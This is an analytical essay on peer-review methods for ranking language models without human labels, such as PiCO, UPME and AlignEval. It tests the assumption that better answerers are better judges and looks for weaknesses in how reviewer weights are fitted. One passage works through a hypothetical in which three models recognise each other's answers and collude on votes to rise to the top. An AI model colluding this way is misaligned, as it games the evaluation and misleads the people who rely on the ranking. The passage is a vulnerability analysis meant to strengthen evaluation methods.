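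To fit the weights, *UPME* minimises the mean squared error between weights and scores instead of maximising a correlation:

L = (1/m) Σⱼ (Ĝⱼ − wⱼ)²

where *m* is the number of models. The Pearson correlation needs the weights and scores only to lie on a rising straight line, but this loss needs them to be the same numbers. In the four-model example, the settled scores are 1.46 times the weights, which is perfect for *PiCO* but not for *UPME*. Shrinking all the weights would reduce the loss, and if every weight were zero, every score would be zero too and the loss would vanish, leaving no ranking at all. The program presumably rescales the scores or has some other way to prevent this, though the two equations don't include one.

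The algorithm printed in the paper's supplement does something else. After each comparison, it updates the score with a moving average:

Gⱼ ← (1 − α) · Gⱼ + α · S

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the newest verdict counts compared with the earlier ones. This keeps the scores on a similar scale to single verdicts, so comparing them directly with the weights makes more sense. But these steps no longer include the reviewer's weight. If the program followed them literally, the scores would not depend on the weights, and the best fit would set each weight equal to the model's score. The final ranking would then come from reviews that all count equally.

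The omission is probably a mistake, since the main text describes computing new scores from the updated weights in every round. Anyone reimplementing *UPME* would still have to choose between the equation and the algorithm, and only the equation uses the consistency assumption.

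## Can weights and scores agree and still be wrong?

They can. The optimisation searches for weights that agree with the scores they produce, but many different sets of weights do so perfectly, and some of them rank the models in opposite orders.

To see why, put all the marks in a table V, with a row for each model that receives marks and a column for each reviewer. In *PiCO*, each entry is a number of votes. The basic response score is then

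G = Vw

In the four-model example, A's score is 0.9 times B's weight, plus 0.7 times C's, plus 0.3 times D's. The formula is linear, so doubling all the weights doubles all the scores. Algebra can therefore show what the objective does not determine, regardless of which program is used to fit the weights.

### Turning the ranking upside down

If every weight changes sign, every score changes sign too, because V(−w) = −Vw. The correlation between weights and scores stays the same, but the ranking reverses. In the four-model example, the weights −1, −0.94, −0.70 and −0.41 fit just as well as the settled ones and put D first. *UPME*'s error doesn't change either, because it squares the differences.

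The program therefore has to rule out negative weights. The final version of *PiCO* states that weights must be above 0 and at most 1, while the earlier version gave no range. In both versions, the printed algorithm draws its starting weights from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), which can produce negative numbers, and has no step that moves them into range. The published rankings clearly put the better models at the top, so the program probably has such a step or starts from mostly positive weights.

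The same ambiguity appears in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, by Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026). Their statistical model estimates the language models' quality and the judges' reliability together, using only the judges' verdicts. They prove that the verdicts determine both, apart from a shift in the quality scores and a rescaling by any nonzero number. A negative number would reverse the ranking, so they require every judge's reliability to be positive. In effect, this assumes that the judges generally prefer better answers.

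### A whole family of perfect fits

Positive weights don't solve the problem. The Pearson correlation is 1 whenever the scores and weights lie on a rising straight line:

Vw = aw + b, with a > 0

With 15 models, this gives 15 equations for 17 unknowns (the 15 weights, a and b). One of the two extra unknowns only sets the overall size of the weights, but the other, a, can change the ranking.

In the four-model example, the weights 1.225, 1.231, 1.163 and 1.084 produce scores of 2.25, 2.31, 1.63 and 0.84. Each score is 10 × (weight − 1), so the correlation is perfect, and B is in first place. Dividing all the weights by 1.231 brings them into *PiCO*'s permitted range without changing the ranking. Here are four of the possible solutions, scaled so that the largest weight is 1:

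| a | Weights of A, B, C, D | Scores of A, B, C, D | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.46 | 1, 0.94, 0.70, 0.41 | 1.46, 1.38, 1.02, 0.60 | A |
| 2 | 1, 0.97, 0.77, 0.53 | 1.57, 1.51, 1.10, 0.62 | A |
| 10 | 0.995, 1, 0.945, 0.881 | 1.83, 1.88, 1.33, 0.68 | B |
| 100 | 0.999, 1, 0.994, 0.987 | 1.89, 1.99, 1.39, 0.70 | B |

The top row shows the result of repeated reweighting, and the bottom row is almost an equal vote. The leader changes when a is about 4.3. A and B then have equal weights and D has three-quarters as much, the same threshold for D's weight as before.

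The pattern is easier to see from a formula for the weights. When a is greater than 1.46, they are proportional to

**1** + V**1**/a + V²**1**/a² + …

where **1** is a list of ones. The first term gives every reviewer the same weight. V**1** is the list of plain totals, and the later terms are the totals after one, two or more rounds of reweighting. If a is large, the weights are nearly equal and follow the order of the plain totals. As a falls towards 1.46, the reweighted totals matter more and more.

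Maximising the correlation therefore can't settle how strongly to reweight, and this holds for any table of votes whose plain totals aren't all equal. Some set of positive weights always gives a correlation of exactly 1 and leaves the models in the order of their plain totals. Such weights exist even if the reviewers choose winners by tossing coins, because chance will give some models a few more votes than others. So even a perfect correlation after fitting is no evidence for the consistency assumption.

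### Two camps

Suppose a pool of five models splits into a group of three and a group of two. Every model gives 1 to the other members of its own group and 0 to the models in the other group. If the three have weights of 1 and the two have weights of 0, the scores are 2, 2, 2, 0 and 0. If the weights are reversed, the scores are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. Weights and scores correlate perfectly in both cases, but the rankings are opposite.

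The problem arises even without weights of exactly zero, which *PiCO* doesn't allow. The larger camp wins with a perfect correlation whenever its members have more weight than those of the smaller camp, and the smaller camp does so whenever its members have more than twice as much weight as those of the larger one. An optimiser that starts in either region can't improve the correlation, so the winner depends on the starting weights.

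Repeated reweighting always favours the larger camp. Starting from equal weights, the scores are 2 for the three and 1 for the two. The smaller camp's relative weight halves in every round, from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25, until it has almost no influence. The marks don't show which camp judges better, so the result would be the same even if the two were excellent judges and the three merely shared a taste for long answers.

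Real models are unlikely to divide this cleanly. If each camp gives the other 0.1 instead of 0, repeated reweighting leads to a single set of weights, in which each model in the smaller camp has 28% of the weight of each model in the larger one. But weights and scores can still correlate perfectly with either camp ahead. For example, if the three models in the larger camp have weights of 0.4 and the two in the smaller camp have weights of 1, the smaller camp's models score 1.12 and the larger camp's score 1.

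A small minority can also gain by colluding. Suppose 15 models are equally good and 12 of them vote honestly, so the honest votes split evenly. The other three always vote for each other against outsiders, though they would have to recognise one another's answers, because the names are hidden. When one of the three faces an honest model, the other 13 models can review the pair. Its two allies vote for it and the 11 honest reviewers split, so it gets an average of 7.5 votes out of 13, or 58%, which is enough to put all three at the top.

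With equal weights, eliminating the lowest scorers makes this worse. The honest models have the low scores, so nine of them lose their votes, leaving the three colluders and three honest models as reviewers. A colluder facing an eliminated model now gets 3.5 votes out of 5, or 70%. The rescaling used by Li and colleagues would be worse still, because all 12 honest models are tied for last and would lose their votes at once.

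### Why zero is the best fit for UPME's equation

*UPME*'s squared-error loss removes the freedom to choose a and b, but it is also zero when all the weights are zero. In the four-model example, no other set of weights makes the loss zero. Nonzero weights would have to satisfy Vw = w, which means reweighting would leave them unchanged, but here it multiplies the settled weights by 1.46. Ordinary gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss, would therefore shrink them all towards zero if it ran for long enough.

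The weights would be pulled strongly towards zero at the scale of the real experiment. Over its 1,500 judgments, each of the six models takes part in 500 comparisons. If the average mark is 0.45 and all the weights are 1, a typical score is 225. The loss is then about 50,000, and cutting every weight to 0.1 reduces it to about 500 without improving the ranking.

Zhang and colleagues started their program from 64 different settings and report that, within 30 passes, the loss fell and the match with the human-labelled benchmark improved. The program evidently doesn't collapse to a useless ranking, so the result probably depends on something outside the loss equation.

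### What else decides the result

These results are for the linear score. In ordinary Elo, the scores aren't a fixed table multiplied by the weights, so reversing all the weights would not exactly reverse the scores.

*PiCO*'s published Elo scores suggest that the difference may be small in practice. On each of the three question sets, the 15 models' scores add up to 15,000, apart from rounding. This fits a program that starts every model at 1,000 points and gives the winner whatever it takes from the loser. The huge gaps between models suggest that the program also adds up the adjustments without updating the ratings in between. If so, each win adds half a point and each loss subtracts half a point, multiplied by the reviewer's weight and perhaps a fixed factor. The score is then linear again, apart from the starting 1,000, so both the sign reversal and the family of perfect fits return.

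Ning and colleagues repeated the fitting 1,000 times with different random seeds and report that the weights converge. The linear objective alone wouldn't produce this, because many different sets of weights fit it perfectly. If the runs do end at nearly the same weights, something else must be narrowing the choice. The starting weights may all be similar, or the optimiser may tend to follow the same path. The Elo formula and the elimination of weak reviewers could also contribute.

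According to its instructions, Ning and colleagues' released code also lets the user set the number of passes the optimisation makes. If the optimisation stops before the correlation reaches its maximum, that number affects the final weights. These choices don't make the ranking wrong, but they mean that it doesn't come from the consistency assumption alone. Getting the same answer every time doesn't make it right either, since repeated reweighting gives the same answer in the two-camp example however accurate the larger camp is.

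### When is the agreed ranking right?

A simple model shows what has to be true. Suppose reviewer *s* picks the better of two answers with probability pₛ, whichever models wrote them, and the reviewers make their mistakes independently. On each question, the better model's expected lead in weighted votes is

Σₛ wₛ(2pₛ − 1)

A reviewer that is right 80% of the time adds 0.6 times its weight to the sum, one that guesses adds nothing, and one that is right 40% of the time subtracts 0.2 times its weight. The better model comes out ahead over enough questions if the sum is positive, meaning that the reviewers are better than chance on balance.

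If every reviewer is better than chance, the sum is positive for any positive weights. All the perfect fits then tend towards the same order, apart from a complication about self-review, so it hardly matters which one the program finds. Equal weights would also produce that order, so under these conditions good weights only reduce the number of questions needed.

The saving can still be large. Suppose one reviewer is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. Compared with equal weights, giving each weaker reviewer half the strong one's weight roughly halves the number of questions needed for a given level of certainty, while giving each twice the strong one's weight roughly doubles it. If scores reflect answering ability, weighting by score therefore saves questions when better answerers are also better judges, but requires more when the best answerers are the worst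 judges.

Weights matter more when many reviewers are worse than chance, perhaps because they tend to favor the same confident but wrong answers, but the scores are then a poor guide to the weights. Suppose the best two of five models judge correctly 70% of the time and the other three only 30%. The better models are also the better judges, as the assumption requires. But with equal weights, the best model finishes last, with 4.8 votes per question compared with 6.8 for the third-best. Repeated reweighting gives the best model's vote the least weight and leaves the model in last place.

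Even the right weights would not fix this ranking if the program simply adds up votes, because models can't vote for themselves. If only the best two reviewers have any weight, each receives votes only from the other and gets 2.1 per question, while the third-best model receives votes from both and gets 3.4. Dividing by the number of votes available corrects this. The best two models then win 70% of the votes available to them, and the third wins 57%. The effect is small in a large pool where no reviewer has much more weight than the rest.

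Mistakes also have to be independent enough that agreement is a sign of being right. Dhurandhar, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, work out how shared errors affect a simpler method. It takes three models at a time, and each judges the other two by how closely their answers match its own. The two better models are certain to identify the worst one if

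a₃ < a₁ + a₂ − 1 − m

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the shares of questions the models answer correctly, from best to worst, and m is the largest share of questions on which two of them give the same wrong answer. Put another way, the worst model's error rate must exceed the other two error rates and m added together. If the better two are wrong on 10% and 20% of the questions and no errors coincide, the third must be wrong on more than 30%. If shared errors can reach 10% of the questions, it must be wrong on more than 40%.

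Dhurandhar and colleagues use this condition to guarantee the whole ranking except the order of the top two, provided it holds for every group of three models. This is very hard to meet in a large pool, because each model's error rate must exceed the sum of the error rates of the two models ranked just above it. The error rates therefore have to grow at least as fast as the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on). In a pool of 15, the best model could be wrong on no more than about one question in 610.

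The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can still work when the condition isn't met. In the paper's example, models that are right 80%, 60% and 40% of the time fall just short of it, but the two better models still identify the worst. The guarantee also doesn't cover the paper's second method, which repeatedly reweights the judges by how often they win. Dhurandhar and colleagues leave that analysis to future work.

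In their simulations of multiple-choice tests, the rankings were very poor when questions had few possible answers. They explain that on a yes-or-no question, a weak model that wrongly says no will approve of every other model that says no. But even the best of the 25 simulated models was right only half the time. With two options, the majority would then usually be wrong, so the poor rankings reflect both shared errors and judges that are worse than chance.

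The model by Xu and colleagues shows that it is possible to get a unique answer without the consistency assumption. The probability that judge *k* prefers model *i* to model *j* is

σ(γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ))

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the models' quality scores, γₖ is the judge's reliability, and σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A judge with a γ near zero is close to guessing, while a judge with a high γ reacts strongly even to small differences in quality. The judge's own answers play no part, and the judges don't have to be in the pool.

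The answer is unique because this statistical model has to explain much more of the data than the linear score, which keeps only each judge's total votes for each language model. With 15 judges and 15 language models, there are 105 pairs and so 1,575 win rates, which the statistical model must reproduce with 30 numbers. Xu and colleagues' proof requires the language models to differ in quality, because if they were all equally good, the verdicts would contain no information about which judges were reliable.

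A unique answer can still be wrong. Xu and colleagues warn that γ measures only how strongly a judge's verdicts follow the ranking estimated by the fitted model itself, not objective correctness. They also assume that judges' errors are independent given quality and reliability, and leave shared biases to future work. In the two-camp example, the camp of three casts 12 votes per question on pairs from opposite camps, and the camp of two casts 6. The best fit would therefore follow the larger camp's votes and treat the smaller camp's as guesses, even if the smaller camp were right.

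## What did the authors' own tests show?

Since a good fit between weights and scores proves little, a better test of the consistency assumption is whether the resulting ranking matches one made by people. Ning and colleagues ran this comparison for *PiCO*, and Zhang and colleagues ran a similar one for *UPME*. The two teams share three members, so the second test is not independent of the first.

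### How close PiCO came to the human ranking

The 15 models answered questions from Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval (805 instructions drawn from several older tests). People ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first, and many of the others were barely usable as judges. Newer models overtook all 15 long ago.

The simplest measure of success is the number of *inversions*, which are pairs of models that a ranking puts in the opposite order to the human ranking. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, so a perfect ranking has 0 inversions, a fully reversed one has 105, and a random one has 52.5 on average. The final version of the paper mostly reports Kendall's τ, which is the same count on a different scale:

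τ = 1 − 2 × inversions / 105

The table below gives inversions for six ways of weighting the reviewers. *PRD*, by Li and colleagues, reweights the reviewers repeatedly, and *PRE*, by Chu and colleagues (2024), sets the weights with an exam that requires human labels. The first three rows come from Ning and colleagues' test of the assumption, which used hand-set weights that followed the human ranking or its reverse, in steps from 1 down to 0.

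| Reviewer weights | Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse of the human ranking | 26 | 25 | 26 |
| Equal | 24 | 22 | 22 |
| Following the human ranking | 23 | 21.5 | 21 |
| *PRD* | 17 | 17 | 19 |
| *PRE* | 15 | 17 | 19 |
| Full *PiCO* | 12 | 14.5 | 17 |

(The figures in the first three rows are calculated from the published τ values. The paper seems to have swapped the Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench headings for this test, because the figures match those in its main results only if the two columns trade places. The table corrects for this.)

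*PiCO* did best on all three question sets. It had a quarter to a half fewer inversions than equal weights, 2 to 5 fewer than *PRD*, and 2 to 3 fewer than *PRE*, even though *PRE* uses human labels. These are averages over four runs, which differed little. But the runs used the same models and questions, so they don't show how the margins would change with a different pool.

*PiCO* also needed fairly little data. With 40% of the reviews, it still had about 12 inversions on Chatbot Arena and about 17 on AlpacaEval. On MT-Bench, the average rose only to about 16, but the results varied much more from run to run. In the first version of the paper, Ning and colleagues also tried a tenth of the reviews. The fitted weights did no better than equal weights on MT-Bench, where both had 24.5 inversions.

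Readers can work out from the published rankings which pairs the methods got wrong. An appendix table lists the models in what must be the human order, because comparing it with the published *PRD* and *PRE* rankings gives all six of their reported inversion counts. The same order works for all three question sets, so there was evidently only one human ranking. According to the first version of the paper, it came from votes on Chatbot Arena. The rankings for MT-Bench and AlpacaEval were therefore compared with people's opinions of the models' answers to other questions.

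The top five models in that order are GPT-3.5, Guanaco-33B, Vicuna-13B, WizardLM-13B and Vicuna-7B. *PRD*, *PRE* and *PiCO* all put these five above the other ten on every question set, which gets 50 of the 105 pairs right. But they couldn't reliably order the five. Guessing would get 5 of the 10 pairs among them wrong on average. *PiCO* got 4 wrong on Chatbot Arena and 7 on each of the other two sets, and *PRE* got 9 wrong on AlpacaEval.

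All of *PiCO*'s advantage over *PRD* comes from the 45 pairs among the ten weaker models. *PiCO* got 8, about 7 and 10 of those pairs wrong on the three sets, compared with 13, 10 and 13 for *PRD*. A high correlation with the human ranking can therefore mislead anyone choosing between the best models, because it mostly reflects how well the method separates strong models from weak ones and sorts the weak ones.

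### A measure that ignores direction

Ning and colleagues also report *permutation entropy*, a measure borrowed from the study of time series. It looks at short runs of neighbouring models in a ranking and notes how the human ranking would order each run. The published values fit runs of three models, which can be in six possible orders. If p(π) is the share of runs that have order π, the entropy is

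H = −Σ p(π) log p(π)

The entropy is 0 whenever every run has the same order, whether that order is best to worst or worst to best. The measure therefore gives a fully reversed ranking the same perfect value as a correct one.

Less extreme bad rankings can also score well on entropy. Suppose a ranking puts the eight weakest models above the seven strongest but orders each group correctly. It has 56 inversions, which is worse than guessing. Yet 11 of its 13 runs are in the right order, so its entropy is only 0.54. Lower entropy is supposed to be better, and *PiCO*'s best published result is 0.94.

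*PiCO*'s published results show that a ranking with more inversions can have a better entropy score. When Dolly-12B was the only reviewer on Chatbot Arena, its ranking had 71 inversions and an entropy of 1.57. GPT4All-13B's had 35 inversions but a slightly worse entropy, 1.60. An improvement in entropy alone would therefore mean little, but *PiCO*'s good results don't depend on entropy, since inversions show the same pattern.

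### Why did the true ranking help so little?

The weighting test is the paper's most direct evidence for the assumption. If better answerers are better judges, giving them more weight should improve the ranking, and giving them less should make it worse. Both happened on all three question sets, and Ning and colleagues conclude that the test validates the assumption.

The effect is small, however. Weights that follow the human ranking removed only one inversion on Chatbot Arena and AlpacaEval compared with equal weights, and half an inversion on MT-Bench. Reversing the weights added two to four inversions. Even the reversed weights did far better than guessing, and better than the average model judging alone, which had 33 to 39 inversions. Pooling many reviewers evidently mattered more than how much weight each one had.

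The first version of the paper reports more mixed results. On AlpacaEval's questions, weights in human order and weights in reverse order both gave 21 inversions, and equal weights gave 22. Yet the paper states that the reversed weights did worse in all scenarios. On MT-Bench, human-order weights and equal weights tied at 22. Human-order weights clearly beat equal weights only on Chatbot Arena, with 19 inversions compared with 22.

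Oddly, weights based on the true ranking barely beat equal weights, while *PiCO* did much better without access to that ranking. One reason is that the last row of the published test, labelled as random starting weights plus consistency optimisation, contains the figures for the full method, which also removes weak reviewers. With 15 evenly spaced weights, the top five reviewers have 57% of the total weight, compared with 33% under equal weights. Elimination gives those five all or nearly all of the weight. Ning and colleagues also find that *PRE* generally improves as it drops more reviewers, so the benefit of elimination doesn't depend on fitting weights to scores.

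Removing reviewers may not be the whole explanation. The first version's description of the experiments contains no mention of it, and the fitted weights there still gave 14, 18 and 17.5 inversions, 3.5 to 5 fewer than weights in human order.

The scoring rule probably matters too. The equal-weight results are identical to those of a method that counts votes, so the weighting test apparently used plain vote counts. But the published *PRD* scores look like Elo scores, since they add up to 15,000, as *PiCO*'s do. *PRD* keeps every reviewer except the lowest scorer, yet it had 17 inversions on Chatbot Arena, compared with 23 for weights based on the human ranking. *PRD* is unlikely to have found a better order for the reviewers than the human ranking, so the spacing of the weights or the scoring rule must explain much of the gap.

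Vote counts also put strong models at a disadvantage in this test. No model can vote for itself, so the top model can't receive the vote with the most weight, whereas the bottom model misses only a vote with zero weight. With 15 evenly spaced weights, the total weight available to the top model is about 13% less than for the bottom model. Reversed weights favor the strong models instead. If self-reviews were excluded, as the algorithm specifies, the test therefore understates how much good weights help.

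A fairer test would keep the scoring rule and the set of reviewers fixed and change only the weights. Without that test, it isn't clear how much of *PiCO*'s success comes from fitting the weights to the scores and how much comes from eliminating reviewers or from its way of counting wins.

### Which models judged well on their own?

Ning and colleagues also let each model judge all the answer pairs alone and counted the inversions in its ranking. This measures judging ability separately from any weights. The table lists the models in human order, next to the place that *PiCO* gave their answers when it used rank-based scores. (These are the scores whose rankings best match the reported inversions.)

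| Model, in human order | Inversions as only reviewer: Arena, MT-Bench, AlpacaEval | Place in *PiCO*'s ranking: Arena, MT-Bench, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 11, 12, 16 | 2, 5, 5 |
| Guanaco-33B | 28, 21, 20 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Vicuna-13B | 23, 20, 17 | 5, 2, 2 |
| WizardLM-13B | 19, 17, 17 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Vicuna-7B | 20, 21, 23 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Koala-13B | 23, 43, 31 | 6, 7, 6 |
| GPT4All-13B | 35, 45, 42 | 8, 8, 8 |
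| MPT-7B | 52, 39, 34 | 7, 6, 9 |
| OASST-Pythia-12B | 42, 50, 47 | 10, 10, 11 |
| Alpaca-13B | 73, 49, 34 | 15, 12, 15 |
| FastChat-T5-3B | 30, 29, 22 | 11, 13, 10 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 55, 33, 34 | 9, 9, 7 |
| StableLM-7B | 44, 63, 56 | 12, 11, 12 |
| Dolly-12B | 71, 46, 54 | 13, 14, 13 |
| LLaMA-13B | 56, 35, 50 | 14, 15, 14 |

GPT-3.5 alone had fewer inversions than the full *PiCO* method on all three sets. Ning and colleagues describe the strongest model in the pool as an upper bound that their method nearly reaches without knowing which model it is. That is fair, because someone without human labels wouldn't know to pick GPT-3.5. They could pick the model with the highest *PiCO* score, but that was WizardLM-13B, which had 19, 17 and 17 inversions. *PiCO* had fewer on two sets and tied on the third, so combining several reviewers was better than relying on the top scorer.

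The results for GPT-3.5 also show why the two parts of the assumption need separate tests. People ranked its answers first, and it was the best judge, which fits the assumption. But on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval its answers came fifth in *PiCO*'s ranking, so a method that weights reviewers by score would give four worse judges more weight.

FastChat-T5-3B is also an exception, because it ranked higher as a judge than for its answers. People ranked it 11th and *PiCO* ranked it between 10th and 13th, but it was the fifth- to seventh-best judge. On AlpacaEval it had 22 inversions, one fewer than Vicuna-7B. *PiCO* eliminated it as a reviewer on all three question sets because its answers scored badly.

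These are exceptions to a fairly strong pattern. The table below gives Spearman correlations calculated from the published figures. A positive correlation means that models with better answers tended to have fewer inversions as judges.

| Judging alone, compared with | Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PiCO*'s score for the model's answers | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Human ranking, all 15 models | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
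| Human ranking, ten weaker models only | 0.61 | −0.05 | 0.57 |

The first row supports weighting by score in this pool, because models with higher scores were usually better judges. It also makes the weak result of the weighting test more puzzling. *PiCO*'s scores track judging ability about as well as the human ranking does, so ordering the reviewers better can't explain most of *PiCO*'s advantage over weights in human order.

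The link is also much weaker among models of similar ability. Among the ten weaker models, it disappears on MT-Bench, where LLaMA-13B gave the worst answers of the ten but was the third-best judge. Much of the overall correlation comes from the gap between the top five models and the rest. The link might therefore be weaker in a pool of models that are all fairly good, although ten models are too few to measure it precisely.

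The way the test counts inversions may also exaggerate the link between answering and judging. A single reviewer judged all the pairs, apparently including those with its own answers. If every model ranked itself first and put the others in the correct order, GPT-3.5 would have no inversions, the second-best model would have one, and so on up to 14 for LLaMA-13B. The correlation between answering and judging would then be perfect, even though all the models judged the others equally well. Models ranking themselves too high can't explain most of the differences in the table, since many weak models had at least 30 more inversions than GPT-3.5. But removing each reviewer's own answers before counting would eliminate this effect.

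### UPME's test on six models

Zhang and colleagues repeated the weighting test on questions about images. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 11B Vision. These models are newer than *PiCO*'s but are also now well behind the best. They checked the peer-review scores against each model's score on MMStar or ScienceQA, two benchmarks with questions and answers written by people. The table gives the correlation between the two sets of scores.

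| Reviewer weights | MMStar: Pearson, Spearman | ScienceQA: Pearson, Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse of the benchmark ranking | 0.607, 0.486 | 0.334, 0.257 |
| Equal | 0.725, 0.771 | 0.463, 0.686 |
| Following the benchmark ranking | 0.807, 0.829 | 0.760, 0.771 |
| Full *UPME* | 0.944, 0.972 | 0.814, 0.886 |

The results again follow the order the assumption predicts, and the effect looks larger than in *PiCO*'s test. On ScienceQA, good weights raised the Pearson correlation from 0.463 to 0.760. The Spearman correlation rose much less, so the weights mainly improved the spacing between the models' scores rather than their ranking.

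Six models are too few to establish much. On MMStar, the Spearman correlations for equal weights and for weights in benchmark order differ by 0.06, as much as swapping two neighbouring models in a ranking would change them. That is well below the typical variation between runs with equal weights, 0.16. A standard 95% confidence interval for the Pearson correlation of 0.807 runs from about 0 to 0.98. The comparison between weightings is somewhat more precise because both use the same six models, but it is still weak evidence about other pools of models.

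The single-judge results broadly fit the assumption. On MMStar, the Pearson correlation was 0.878 when GPT-4o judged alone, 0.864 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.780 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 0.314 for Llama 3.2 and 0.095 for Claude 3 Haiku. No model judged itself, so each correlation covers a different set of five models. GPT-4o alone did better than all six judges weighted equally, as GPT-3.5 did in *PiCO*'s pool. But the full *UPME* method beat GPT-4o alone on both benchmarks.

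*UPME* improves on plain peer review by changing several things at once, including how reviewers score answers. Zhang and colleagues ran an *ablation*, a test of a method with some of its parts removed, to see how much each part of the score contributes.

| Parts of the score in use | Pearson, MMStar | Pearson, ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|
| Plain peer review | 0.727 | 0.457 |
| Image–text similarity only | 0.785 | 0.548 |
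| Correctness only | 0.854 | 0.713 |
| Visual reasoning only | 0.873 | 0.701 |
| Visual reasoning and similarity | 0.903 | 0.775 |
| All three | 0.944 | 0.814 |

The second row apparently doesn't use the reviewers' verdicts, since image–text similarity comes from CLIP, yet it still beats plain peer review. The ablation doesn't test the full scoring system with equal weights, which would show how much the fitted weights contribute. So the rise from 0.725 with equal weights to 0.944 with full *UPME* doesn't measure how much the consistency assumption helps.

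In another change, reviewers write their own questions. Zhang and colleagues report that this raised the accuracy of the reviewers' correctness verdicts from 64.2% to 87.8% on MMStar and from 60.3% to 79.6% on ScienceQA. The size of the gain is uncertain, because elsewhere they give an average of only 74.5% for *UPME*, up from 61.6%. People agreed with 95.9% of the verdicts on MMStar, up from 71.1%, but some annotators saw the reviewer's verdict before saying whether they agreed, which may have swayed them. A second measure, probably from annotators who chose without seeing the verdict, was 89.8%.

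Letting reviewers choose the questions also favors the assumption in a way that a fixed set wouldn't. If strong reviewers ask more revealing questions, their verdicts may deserve extra weight even if they judge answers no more accurately than weak reviewers do.

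## Do models that rank higher at answering also rank higher at judging?

Models that rank higher at answering usually also rank higher at judging when the pool covers a wide range of ability. Among models that are close in ability, the link is much weaker, and it barely appears in some recent tests of judging.

### Fifteen models in both roles

The most direct evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who ranked 15 models, from Gemma 2 2B to Qwen 2.5 72B and GPT-4o mini, as both answerers and judges. They ranked the models as answerers by win rate against an older GPT-4, with GPT-4o as the judge, and as judges by how well their verdicts on the same pairs of answers matched GPT-4o's.

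Liu and colleagues measured the match with *Cohen's kappa*, which discounts the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of verdicts on which the two agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each picks each option. Suppose GPT-4o prefers the older GPT-4's answer in 80% of comparisons. A model that always picks the older GPT-4's answer, without reading anything, agrees with GPT-4o 80% of the time, but its kappa is 0. A model that picks the older GPT-4's answer 80% of the time and agrees with GPT-4o on 90% of comparisons has a kappa of 0.69.

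The table gives the Spearman correlation between the two rankings on three sets of questions. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult, mostly technical requests, and WildBench has a broader mix that includes creative writing.

| Questions | All comparisons | Only those where GPT-4o was consistent |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 0.743 | 0.839 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.793 | 0.971 |
| WildBench | – | 0.938 |

The correlations are high and barely change when any one model is left out. Liu and colleagues suggest that the link is stronger on Arena-Hard than on AlpacaEval because technical answers are easier to judge objectively.

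GPT-4o judged every pair of answers in both orders, and the last column uses only the pairs on which its verdict stayed the same. Liu and colleagues discarded the rest, which made up 58% of the comparisons on AlpacaEval and 51% on Arena-Hard. They argue that in these cases the answers were too similar to tell apart or GPT-4o was guessing.

The filter probably also helps by removing the advantage models get from sharing GPT-4o's position bias. When GPT-4o contradicts itself, it picks the same position in both orders, for example whichever answer comes first. A model that also favours the first position then agrees with GPT-4o every time, while a model that prefers the same answer in either order agrees exactly half the time. This is a good reason to prefer the filtered figures, but they cover only the clearer half of the comparisons, and reviewers in a peer-review pool have to judge the close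 ones too.

Liu and colleagues also used each of the 15 models in turn as the reference judge for the others. The correlations were generally lower than with GPT-4o, especially when the reference was a small model such as Llama 3 8B, but with Llama 3 70B the correlation on Arena-Hard was still about 0.9.

### Ranking models by their judging alone

If models rank similarly enough at judging and answering, a test of judging can replace a test of answering. Liu and colleagues built such a test, AlignEval, from 2,671 of the Arena-Hard comparisons. A new model only has to pick the better answer in each pair, so nobody needs to evaluate answers of its own. One version of the test uses GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard, and the other uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

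They ranked 23 models this way and compared the results with a version of Chatbot Arena's ranking that adjusts for answer style. The Spearman correlation was 0.856 for the GPT-4o version and 0.885 for the Claude version. When GPT-4o evaluated the models' own answers instead, the correlation was 0.911. Judging ability therefore predicted human votes almost as well as evaluating the answers directly.

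Averaging either AlignEval ranking with the ranking from IFEval raised the correlation to 0.946. IFEval is a set of 541 instructions that a program can check, such as a limit on length. The combined figure is weaker evidence about judging than it seems, because IFEval alone reached 0.919.

AlignEval infers answering ability from judging, the reverse of what *PiCO* does. A correlation is the same in both directions, so the evidence bears on both methods. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that someone could train a model specifically to judge, which would raise its AlignEval rank without improving its answers. *PiCO* has the same weakness, because it would give that model a low weight even though it is an excellent reviewer.

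### Could the correlation be shared taste?

The main experiment used GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard for ranking models both as answerers and as judges. Suppose those verdicts favor answers with headings and bullet points. Models that write that way will win more comparisons, and if they also favor that style when judging, their verdicts will match GPT-4o's more often. The two rankings would then agree even if the formatting made the answers no better.

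The published scores for the 23 models can be used to check whether better answerers are also better judges, because they include different standards for each role. They also include a test of judging based on HelpSteer3, a collection of comparisons by human annotators. Liu and colleagues kept only the clear preferences from that collection. In the table below, the first two figures for all 23 models and the whole last column were calculated from the published scores. Liu and colleagues reported the other figures.

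| Standard for judging | Standard for answering | Correlation, all 23 models | Correlation, ten highest in Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | Chatbot Arena voters | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chatbot Arena voters | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| HelpSteer3 annotators | Chatbot Arena voters | 0.81 | 0.19 |

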